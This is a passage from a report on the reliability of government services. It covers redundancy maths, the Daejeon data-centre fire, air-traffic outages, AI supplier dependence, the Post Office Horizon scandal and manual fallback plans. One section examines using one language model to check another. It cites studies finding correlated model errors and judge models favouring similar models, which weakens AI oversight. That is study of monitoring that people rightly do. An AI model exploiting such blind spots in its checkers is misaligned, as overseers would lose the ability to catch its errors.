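The same method gives results for other arrangements, assuming that a shared fault disables every copy:

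| Arrangement | Share of failures with a common cause | Everything fails on about |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Not applicable | 1 day in 100 |
| Two systems | None | 1 day in 10,000 |
| Two systems | A tenth | 1 day in 925 |
| Three systems | A tenth | 1 day in 999 |
| Two systems | A twentieth | 1 day in 1,694 |

Adding a third system barely helps, because a power cut that stops two machines on the same supply would stop a third on that supply too. Halving the risk of such shared failures helps much more, and it may cost less if it only requires connecting the backup to a different power supply.

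The beta of one tenth in this example is only an illustration. Nuclear engineers can estimate beta from long records of failed pumps and valves, but a ministry with a handful of data centres has few double failures to count. The model is also crude, since some shared faults slow a backup down without stopping it. Buyers can still use it to question a supplier who multiplies two small probabilities to get a tiny one, because that calculation assumes beta is zero.

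### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, contractors were moving ageing lithium-ion batteries off a server floor in Daejeon, South Korea, as a safety precaution. The building belonged to the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs much of the government's computing. One battery pack overheated uncontrollably and started a fire that burned for almost a day, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). More than 200 firefighters fought the fire.

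The fire destroyed 96 systems in one computer room. It also disabled the building's cooling, so officials switched off hundreds of undamaged systems before they could overheat. Officials first put the number of affected systems at 647. They corrected it to 709 about two weeks later, after restoring the management software that held the full list.

According to figures from the office of Yoon Kunyoung, a member of parliament, only 28 of the 647 systems in the first count (4.3 per cent) had a standby server and 19 (2.9 per cent) had replicated storage. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. NIRS said it copied more than 60 per cent of major systems' data every day, but Asia Business Daily reported that only 352 systems had a remote backup.

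The worst permanent loss came when the fire destroyed G-Drive, the online storage where officials kept their work documents. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies reportedly lost everything they had saved there. NIRS said G-Drive had no outside backup because it held a great deal of data on slow equipment. Officials could eventually replace the servers in the other systems, but they could not restore G-Drive's files without a second copy.

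South Korea had planned for a disaster of this kind since 2008, when a government security plan proposed a backup centre in Gongju. The centre was meant to keep services going even if the Daejeon and Gwangju data centres both stopped, and the government planned to finish it by 2012. Two new feasibility reviews and seven failed attempts to choose a contractor delayed the start of construction until 2019. Builders finished the shell in May 2023. That November, the government's network failed for other reasons, and officials changed the plan so that Gongju would run as an active-active site. At the end of May 2025, the work was 66.9 per cent complete and the centre was due to open in October, but the fire happened before it opened.

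The 2023 change of plan was sensible engineering, since an active-active site would have kept services running through the fire. But it meant that a finished building protected almost nothing for nearly two years. Ordinary standby servers for a few dozen essential systems would have taken over more slowly, but they might have been ready in time.

Lee Yongseok, the interior ministry official responsible for digital government, blamed budget constraints for the lack of full duplication. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gongju project fell behind in 2024 and spent only 19 billion of its 25 billion won budget that year. The government had required some companies to duplicate their systems after a fire at a private data centre in Pangyo in 2022, and an industry official quoted by Asia Business Daily complained of a double standard.

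The outage began just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays. It disrupted postal deliveries, the Government24 portal and digital identity cards, and bereaved families had trouble booking cremations. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps, while health authorities went back to collecting disease reports by hand. The ministry restored the last systems by 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. By then, parliament had approved 343.4 billion won in the following year's budget to improve disaster recovery and gradually move out of the ageing Daejeon centre.

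In the Daejeon fire, systems and their backups failed together because they were in the same place, so keeping the backups in a second building would have prevented this. Air traffic control has had duplicate equipment for decades, but its recent failures had other causes, which a second building would not have removed.

### Damaged data: the American pilot-notice outage of 2023

The FAA's Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM) system warns pilots about hazards such as birds and runway construction. When it began to malfunction on the night of 10 January 2023, technicians switched to the backup. The backup read the same damaged data and also failed, according to a person familiar with the FAA's review, quoted anonymously in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by*. Technicians had to shut the system down completely to repair it, and the FAA stopped all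 departures for about 90 minutes the next morning.

A week later, FAA (2023) reported its preliminary finding that contractors had caused the fault by unintentionally deleting files while correcting the synchronisation between the live database and a backup database. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack. A third machine reading the same files would have failed like the first two, but technicians might have been able to restart from a clean copy made before the deletion.

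### Identical software: the British flight-planning failure of 2023

Britain's flight-planning system stopped on 28 August 2023 after an airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one at Deauville in France and the other at Devils Lake in North Dakota. NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, described the failure in a preliminary report the following week.

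The program had to work out which part of the route crossed British airspace. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave, found the wrong DVL and could not interpret the result. It then stopped, as its designers had intended, to avoid sending controllers unsafe information. The backup took over and received the same flight plan. It ran the same program, so it made the same error and stopped too. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

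Staff entered flight plans by hand for the rest of the outage, which was far slower, and airlines cancelled or delayed flights across Europe. An independent review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. The program had handled over 15 million flight plans before the one that made it fail.

Buying a second program from a different company would have reduced the risk, but it would have been expensive and might still have failed, since two teams can misread the same specification. A cheaper remedy was to have the program set aside the one plan it could not process for a person to examine, and continue with the rest. Stopping was a reasonable response to a possible hardware fault, because a healthy backup could then take over, but it made no sense for a fault in the program's instructions, because both machines had the same ones.

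### One network: the American ground stop of November 2026

A ground stop is an order that holds departing aircraft at their airports. The FAA imposed one nationwide on 13 November 2026, from about 3.30 p.m. until 8.15 p.m. Eastern time, according to Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. It was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

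Bedford gave Congress the FAA's account on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a device in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a programme to replace copper wires with optical fibre. He had tried and failed on 21 October. When he came back on 13 November, the main fibre line had a fault he didn't know about, which prevented the device from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying the technician "ultimately forced it through".

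This set off a chain reaction on the backup copper line that flooded the network with messages. Bedford had earlier put the rate at 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The messages overwhelmed older routers, the machines that direct network traffic. Soon radar and radio signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that guide aircraft at high altitude. At times the trouble affected both the primary and backup lines, so switching lines did not guarantee controllers a stable signal.

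The FAA had misjudged how far a fault could spread. When a senator asked Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy replied that his department had considered the site very remote, with little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. El Dorado is far from any major airport, but it was directly connected to everything else on the network.

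Officials were also reassured that contractors had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. Even if all those installations were comparable, 68 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. They also provide little evidence about installing the device on a faulty line. And the earlier installations may not all have been trouble-free, because WSVN reported that another router, installed in Texas a few weeks before, had also malfunctioned.

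The companies dispute much of the rest. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, says it isn't a router and worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. HPE also told the trade publication CRN that it is not the manufacturer whose software needs changing (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

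The government's two witnesses also gave different explanations. Duffy called the outage "our vendor's error" and said the router was sound. Bedford also blamed a bad installation, but he thought it had exposed a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three conditions coincided. Duffy accused L3Harris of failing to hand over its logs, and the company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and the FAA's supervision of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

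Everyone involved has something at stake. The companies face questions about liability, and Duffy was asking Congress for another US$50.1 billion (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*). The FAA's analysis is still preliminary. But a bad configuration and a design flaw could both be to blame, and Bedford's explanation, the design flaw, matters more for prevention. If one technician's mistake at one site can disturb 17 centres, better training will make outages less frequent but no smaller. The FAA has since disabled a suspect function on about 60 routers and begun searching the network for similar flaws.

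None of these accounts lists AI as a cause. Duffy said SMART, the FAA's new AI tool, played no role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

| Failure | What the backup shared | What would have separated them |
|---|---|---|
| US pilot notices, January 2023 | Damaged data | An older copy that live changes can't reach |
| UK flight planning, August 2023 | The same program | Different software, or setting the bad plan aside |
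| US ground stop, November 2026 | One network | A separate network, or barriers that contain a flood |

Air traffic control could at least stop safely. Aircraft already in the air landed, and the rest waited on the ground. A benefits office cannot stop safely, because its claimants still have rent to pay when the computers are down.

### When the supplier is an AI company

A public service that uses a language model usually sends each question over the internet to computers that the model's maker controls or rents. The answer depends on the service's own software, the network company that carries the traffic, the cloud provider that owns the computers, and the AI company. If the service signs a contract with a second AI company as a backup, the backup may still depend on the same software, network company and cloud provider.

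A backup can fail along with the system it protects when both depend on the same service. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that screens and routes traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent its machines a configuration file that was too big for their software, and the software crashed. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are rival products, but both used Cloudflare, and many people could reach neither. An office that kept a Claude subscription in case ChatGPT went down could have lost both for the same few hours.

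A second supplier can also fail because the first one did. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages. TechCrunch suggested at the time that Claude and Perplexity might have struggled with a rush of people who couldn't use ChatGPT. In the beta-factor model, such a surge counts as a shared cause even if the companies have no equipment in common. A ministry can reduce the risk by paying its second supplier to reserve capacity. Otherwise it will compete for that capacity with everyone else whose first supplier has just failed.

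Several chatbots went down together again on 3 September 2026. Whether such outages come from a shared supplier, a rush of users from a failed chatbot to the others, or chance can't be determined from the timing alone. The cause was similarly unclear in the week of the American ground stop, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others also had failures. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suspected a common vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, thought a common agent very unlikely but couldn't rule it out. The organisations gave separate explanations, including a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and an internal update at Apple. A ministry whose two AI suppliers fail together should ask each for the cause before it continues to treat them as independent.

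Governments can also lose access to a model that still works. In February 2026, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reuters reported that within days the State Department had moved its internal chatbot from Anthropic's model to one of OpenAI's. A federal judge did not block the order until the following month.

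In that case the government cut off its own access, and a second company's model solved the immediate problem. But a foreign government that buys from two American companies could lose both on the same day if the United States restricts exports of AI services, even if its engineers have carefully separated the machines.

Whether a second supplier is independent therefore depends on the failure in question:

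| Arrangement | If one cloud provider fails | If one AI company withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models on the same cloud | Both can stop | The second still works |
| One company's model on two clouds | The second still works | Both stop |
| Two companies' models on two clouds | The second still works | The second still works |

A ministry can easily buy the first arrangement by accident, because large cloud providers sell models from several AI companies through a single account. It can choose two models and believe it has two suppliers, but one failed login system, unpaid bill or regional power cut could cut off access to both. Even the third arrangement has a weak point if all the traffic passes through the same network company or government sign-in page.

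If a ministry runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own servers, no supplier can switch it off. But the ministry is then responsible for keeping those servers running, as NIRS was in Daejeon, and a fire can shut the model down if all the servers are in one building.

Changing models is also harder than changing servers. Two copies of a pension program give the same amount for the same person, but a second language model may respond differently to the ministry's instructions or format its answers in a way that other software can't use. Models from different companies can also make the same errors, which matters more when one is checking the other's work. In an outage, the ministry first needs a replacement that staff have already tried on real questions. Sending that model a small share of ordinary queries every day would show whether its answers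 are usable and would reveal an expired password before an outage.

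## When does a second check in government catch an error?

Governments have backup institutions as well as backup machines. A claimant who loses can usually ask a second official to review the file. The claimant may then be able to go to a tribunal, which can decide the case afresh, and to a court, which rules on whether the decision was lawful. An ombudsman investigates complaints and can ask for the department's papers, while auditors sample decisions even when nobody has complained. Unlike a standby server, these checks can catch a silent failure, but somebody then has to act on the findings. The department behind Robodebt failed to do so for years.

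### The case for overlap

For much of the twentieth century, experts on public administration regarded overlap between agencies as waste. Martin Landau, an American political scientist, attacked this view in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*. He began with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot compensated with other parts of the aircraft. The pilot told him afterwards that the situation had been less serious than it looked, because designers built such safety factors into every plane.

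Landau thought a government could be more reliable than any of its offices. If an efficiency expert removes every overlap, each remaining office becomes a single point of failure. He saw the American constitution, with its two chambers, presidential veto, courts and states, as a redundant design. The argument holds only if one part can do another's work, as a pilot's other controls can when one fails, and if whatever disables the first part does not also disable the second.

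Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on public transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980). In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran the buses and the rapid rail line. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the railway had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two were almost completely independent, a failure at one didn't impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either agency alone.

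Washington, D.C. had one agency for both buses and trains, so on Landau's theory it should have done badly. It did better than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But the merger led managers to concentrate on finishing the railway and neglect bus passengers. Bendor found no clear evidence that merging the organisations had saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

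His remaining case, Minneapolis-St. Paul, concerned planning. Two regional agencies promoted rival transit designs, which gave the state legislature time to think and led to a final plan that no participant had imagined. The rivalry also became unpleasantly personal. Three cases are too few to settle much, and the Washington case suggests that a well-built single system can sometimes do without a rival. But the Bay Area result is good evidence for the narrower claim that separate organisations can cover for each other when they have separate workforces and equipment.

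Much of the overlap in government has nothing to do with reliability. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, cites an official count of 47 American federal programmes for employment and training and 82 for improving teacher quality. He blames congressional committees, which have overlapping responsibilities and strong reasons to defend them. He also describes how scholars defend such duplication. Food stamps and a tax credit for low earners both relieve poverty, they argue, so if one fails the other should still work. That holds only if the two fail independently. If both used the same faulty income record, the same family could lose both.

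### Who can block what

Landau's aeroplane only had to land, but a reviewer can fail in two ways, by letting a wrong decision through or by obstructing a right one. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of failure, which statisticians call type I and type II errors. NASA can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. In a later book, Heimann also applied the theory to the American drug regulator, which can approve a harmful medicine or keep a useful one from AIDS patients.

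Adding a checker reduces one of these errors and usually increases the other. Which one falls depends on who can block a decision. Suppose two independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of wrong decisions and object to 5 per cent of right ones.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of wrong decisions and object to 5 per cent of right ones, and their errors are independent. If either reviewer can block a decision, a wrong one passes only when both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of the time. But a right decision passes only if neither objects, so 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75 per cent of right decisions are blocked. If both must object to block a decision, a wrong one passes unless both catch it, so 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19 per cent of wrong decisions get through, but only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of right ones are blocked.

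For an office that makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, the effect looks like this:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions that pass | Right decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 475 |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 5 | 926 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 95 | 24 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 14 | 69 |

Two reviewers who must both object let through almost twice as many wrong decisions as one reviewer working alone. A panel of three lets through fewer wrong decisions than the single reviewer and blocks fewer correct ones, which may be one reason courts like panels, but it takes three people's time for every case.

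Whether one reviewer should be able to block a decision, or both must object, depends on what the decision does. If it accuses someone of fraud, either reviewer should be able to block it, because a wrong accusation can ruin a person, while a blocked accusation loses the state some money or time. If it pays someone's rent, the worse mistake may be to hold up a payment that was due, so there is a good case for blocking it only when both reviewers object. A minister who promises "additional checks" on a benefit system hasn't said which of these errors the checks will reduce.

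All these figures are based on the assumptions that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that each reviewer works as hard as before. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, questioned both.

### How an extra checker can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure through shared causes of failure, shirking and extra risk-taking.

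Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of a shared cause, a jet engine. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures are explosions of this kind. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, a plane with one engine crashes once in 1,000 flights. With two engines, almost all the risk comes from one of them exploding, and the crash rate is about 0.8 in 1,000 (2 × 0.4). With three, it is about 1.2 in 1,000, which is worse than with one engine.

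Each added engine can fail in a way that destroys the others, so adding one can do harm, whereas a third copy in the beta-factor calculation merely did little good. The same risk arises in government when an office can edit a file that all the others read. A fifth agency with permission to edit a claimant's income record might correct a mistake in it, or might introduce one that the other four then rely on.

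People may take less care if they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. This kind of shirking has no counterpart in engineering, because a standby server doesn't work differently just because another server exists. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applied this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and Norman suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed. That is plausible, but one crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have found the fault.

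In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled a politician who chooses how many agencies to put on a task, knowing that each has its own policy preferences and decides how much effort to make. Having several agencies helps the politician when none of them shares her aims. If even one has aims close to hers, extra agencies help less and may do harm, because each can leave the work to the others.

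A simple game, much cruder than Ting's model, shows how this can happen. An auditor and an ombudsman both want a certain error found, and finding it is worth 10 to each of them. Checking takes 4 off the checker's payoff and succeeds nine times in ten. An auditor working alone will check, since the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and will find the error 90 per cent of the time. If either the auditor or the ombudsman is sure that the other will check, a second check adds only 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, which is less than the 4 it takes. They would do best to agree who goes first. If they don't talk and each guesses independently what the other will do, the stable outcome is that each checks about 62 per cent of the time. Together they then find the error only 80 per cent of the time, less often than the auditor would alone. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, also finds that free-riding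 can make a more redundant system less reliable, even with unlimited money.

Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, that these results depend on how much people slacken. In Sagan's illustration, one guard alone is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also started at 75 per cent, but had each added guard lower the others' effectiveness by a proportion rather than a fixed number of points. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each set of assumptions.

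| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A sixth guard makes the whole force useless under Sagan's assumption, but six guards are nearly perfect under Bunn's mildest one. Bunn noted that there were no public data on which assumption is right, and that large guard forces exist all over the world, which suggests that experienced people don't believe extra guards make a force useless. He added that individual guards can perform better in a larger force. Some guards at American plants said they would run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. A larger team also makes it possible to require that nobody does a critical job alone. Bunn proposed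 collecting data from exercises with mock attackers, designed by people independent of the guards. His argument also applies outside nuclear sites, and a tribunal service could use independently designed tests to find out whether its second reader actually reads the material.

Finally, Sagan worried that people take greater risks when they believe they have a backup. His main example was the Challenger launch of January 1986. Two rubber seals (O-rings) closed a joint in the booster rocket, the second in case the first leaked. On the eve of the launch, engineers warned about the cold, which ended up stiffening both seals. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal.

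Other accounts of Challenger emphasize political pressure to launch or a culture that had come to treat abnormal results as normal. Sagan's explanation is compatible with some of that, and it fits the managers' own statements about the second seal. It is harder to say how common the effect is. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system using Sagan's hypotheses and supported two of them. Shared failures made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse, but extra risk-taking did not by itself cause the system to backfire. A simulation can only work out the consequences of its assumptions, so this result tests Sagan's logic more than it tests how real guards behave.

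### The Post Office: many checks on one set of records

Checks that look separate can miss the same error if they rely on the same evidence, as the Horizon scandal shows. The Post Office, a company owned by the British state, introduced Horizon in its branches from 1999. It was conventional accounting software from Fujitsu, with no machine learning. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and in many cases prosecuted them.

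A false shortfall could lead to a prison sentence despite checks by an auditor, an investigator, lawyers and a court. The auditor compared the cash with a figure from Horizon, so they could count every note correctly and still report money missing. The investigator who interviewed the sub-postmaster and the lawyers who reviewed the evidence started from the auditor's result. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence.

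The inquiry's figures give a rough idea of how little the courts added as the last check. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60, or about one in 18, escaped conviction. Some 236 people went to prison. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, gives about 1,000 as the number convicted, which would make the courts' record no better. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge in the hope of avoiding prison, so no jury tested the computer evidence in their cases.

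Using a different prosecutor didn't guarantee an independent check. In England and Wales the Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor at once. In Scotland and Northern Ireland public prosecutors decided whether to prosecute, but they relied on information from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 the department was still facing complaints about its slow review of those cases.

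Shared records are only part of the explanation. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The company nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Landau's theory and the two-reviewer calculation assume that a checker who finds a fault will report it. Here, people in a position to check had reasons not to report faults, since admitting to one bug would have cast doubt on earlier convictions. Ting's point about preferences applies here, because a second office is most useful when its goals differ from those of the first, and the Post Office's investigators, lawyers and managers all worked for the organisation that was claiming the money.

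The checks that eventually worked came from outside and used different information. Computer Weekly published seven sub-postmasters' stories in 2009, revealing a pattern that no single trial could show. The Post Office hired a forensic accounting firm, Second Sight, and dismissed it in 2015. More than 500 sub-postmasters then sued together. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, but the lawsuit forced it to disclose Fujitsu's internal log of known errors. In December 2019, 20 years after Horizon arrived, a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls. The claimants settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

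The public inquiry into the Post Office scandal examined close to 2.3 million pages of documents and heard from 298 witnesses, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered the harm done and compensation. It found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress and made 19 recommendations. It left responsibility for the disaster to a later volume. The government has tracked its response to the recommendations on a public dashboard since March 2026, last updated on 13 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). A criminal investigation was still under way that summer.

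### Can one AI model check another?

A ministry that is short of reviewers could have a second language model check the first one's work. This would be cheap. Staff who know about the automatic check might skip cases because they expect the model to look at them, but the model doesn't skip cases for that reason. The greater concern is that the two models may have learned the same mistakes, even if they come from rival companies, because those companies train their models on much of the same internet text and use similar methods.

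*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using two good models from different suppliers doesn't ensure that one will catch the other's errors.

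The 60 per cent figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong. To estimate how many of the first model's errors a second model would miss, a ministry also needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose this happens half the time, and the second model checks each answer by answering the question itself and comparing the two. It would then give the same wrong answer in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the first model's errors, and the check would miss them. In the other 70 per cent, the two answers would differ and the case could go to a person.

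Often the second model grades the first one's answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent by chance. The paper's measure of similarity therefore counts only agreement beyond what accuracy would produce, and considers whether the models choose the same wrong answer. The paper found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

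Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests themselves. If the answer key to a question is wrong, every competent model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in one widely used test contained errors. As models improve, such questions will make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. The exact percentages in these studies probably won't carry over to a ministry's work, because newer models have replaced the ones studied and assessing a benefit claim is different from answering a multiple-choice question. Still, the studies make it unreasonable to assume that models' errors are independent without testing for it.

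If two models each miss 10 per cent of wrong decisions and either can block a decision, the ministry would expect them to miss only 1 per cent together, assuming their errors are independent. But if half of one model's misses are also misses for the other, they let through 5 per cent, five times as many as the ministry expected.

Using different evidence may make a check more independent than using a different supplier. If one model summarises a claimant's payslips and another reads only the summary, the second can't detect a payslip that the first left out. Similarly, the Post Office's auditors couldn't find an error in Horizon by counting cash. The checker needs the original documents. For a task such as comparing income with a legal limit, a short fixed-rule program is a better check than another language model, provided someone who knows the law has tested the rule.

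A ministry can check whether two models miss the same errors by planting known errors in old files and recording which ones each model misses. If each model misses 10 out of 100, and 8 of those are the same, the second model catches only 2 errors that the first missed. The ministry might then do better to spend the second model's budget on a person who telephones some of the claimants.

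## What does it take to go back to people and paper?

When staff can't open any files, spare servers and second reviewers don't help, and the service has to fall back on people and paper. This is harder than it sounds because many agencies have thrown out their forms and lost the staff who knew how to fill them in, so they have to build a manual process and keep it in working order. The plan has to specify what triggers the switch, who orders it and which duties continue. It also has to provide records, trained staff, protection for people who miss deadlines, and a way to return to normal without paying anyone twice.

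### Giving the order

Switching to paper too early is wasteful, because staff have to type in every paper claim later. An agency can work out the latest safe time to switch from its impact tolerance. Suppose it has decided that nobody in urgent need should wait more than 24 hours for an emergency payment. If opening the manual route takes 6 hours, and deciding and paying a claim takes another 8, staff must start within 10 hours of the failure, even if technicians keep promising that a repair is close.

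A suspected break-in has no set timetable, so somebody has to act on incomplete evidence. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, noticed unusual activity on its systems on Thursday 26 November 2026. It took its online services down at 9 p.m. that evening, according to Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*. On Saturday it confirmed that someone had tried to gain unauthorised access. Officials said the incident did not involve ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, or any movement of money.

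The department therefore caused the outage itself by stopping its own system, and it did so within hours, whereas Australia took almost ten months to stop its unlawful benefit cancellations. The comparison favours the British department, because an intruder is a more obvious emergency than a doubt about a statute. Even in an obvious emergency, though, an official on duty at nine in the evening can act only if the plan already gives her the authority, and the plan needs to name a deputy in case she can't be reached.

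Hughes reported in *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems* that the DWP took down almost all of its public-facing services. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the speed of the decision but said such shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment". An organisation that can't tell how far an intruder has got must switch off everything the intruder might reach. Stronger barriers between systems might have let the department close fewer of them.

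The claim that the attackers used AI rests on government statements. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that AI tools had been used, and then said he was confirming it. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Downing Street said the same day only that the evidence "suggested" AI. The government has not identified the tools or explained what they did, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding. Claimants faced the same practical problem whether or not the attackers used AI.

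### Choosing what to keep going

A benefits agency's first duty in an outage is to keep paying the people it already pays. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported that the DWP makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion. These payments continued during the outage. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal'* reported that Pat McFadden, the minister in charge, said the department clears payments several days in advance. Friday's money was therefore on its way before the websites closed.

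A lead of several days on payments can't cover a longer outage. UA.News' *UK Department for Work and Pensions deploys 600 staff after cyberattack*, which summarises a BBC report, reports that the department's internal systems were working again while the public was still locked out. That is probably how staff kept preparing payments the following week.

Some people did report missing money, including a student in Birmingham who was waiting for Carer's Allowance and a woman in Cardiff who was expecting £1,600. The department saw no sign that the attack had caused these delays, and with so many payments, a few go wrong on any day. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave 250 people a day without money. People with missing payments could normally check their accounts online, but now they had to join the telephone queue.

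An agency that can't calculate new payments could repeat each person's last one and correct it afterwards. This works well for a pension, which rarely changes from month to month, but less well for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, because the amount depends on the claimant's recent earnings. During the outage, the DWP asked self-employed claimants to report their earnings by telephone or through one of its local jobcentres. It also promised to contact the small number whose payments were at risk because they had missed the deadline.

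New claims are harder, because there is no earlier payment to repeat. Suppose a fictional agency's software normally decides 20,000 claims a day. When the software stops, the agency can assign 500 trained staff to decide claims manually, at 12 each per day, or 6,000 in total. If people keep applying at the usual rate, by telephone and on paper, the backlog grows by 14,000 claims a day and reaches 70,000 after five days.

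Suppose the restored system can decide 25,000 claims a day. That gives the agency 5,000 a day of spare capacity, which clears the pile in 70,000 ÷ 5,000 = 14 days. Changing one assumption at a time shows what the recovery depends on:

| Change to the example | Undecided when the system returns | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | 14 |
| Nobody decides claims by hand | 100,000 | 20 |
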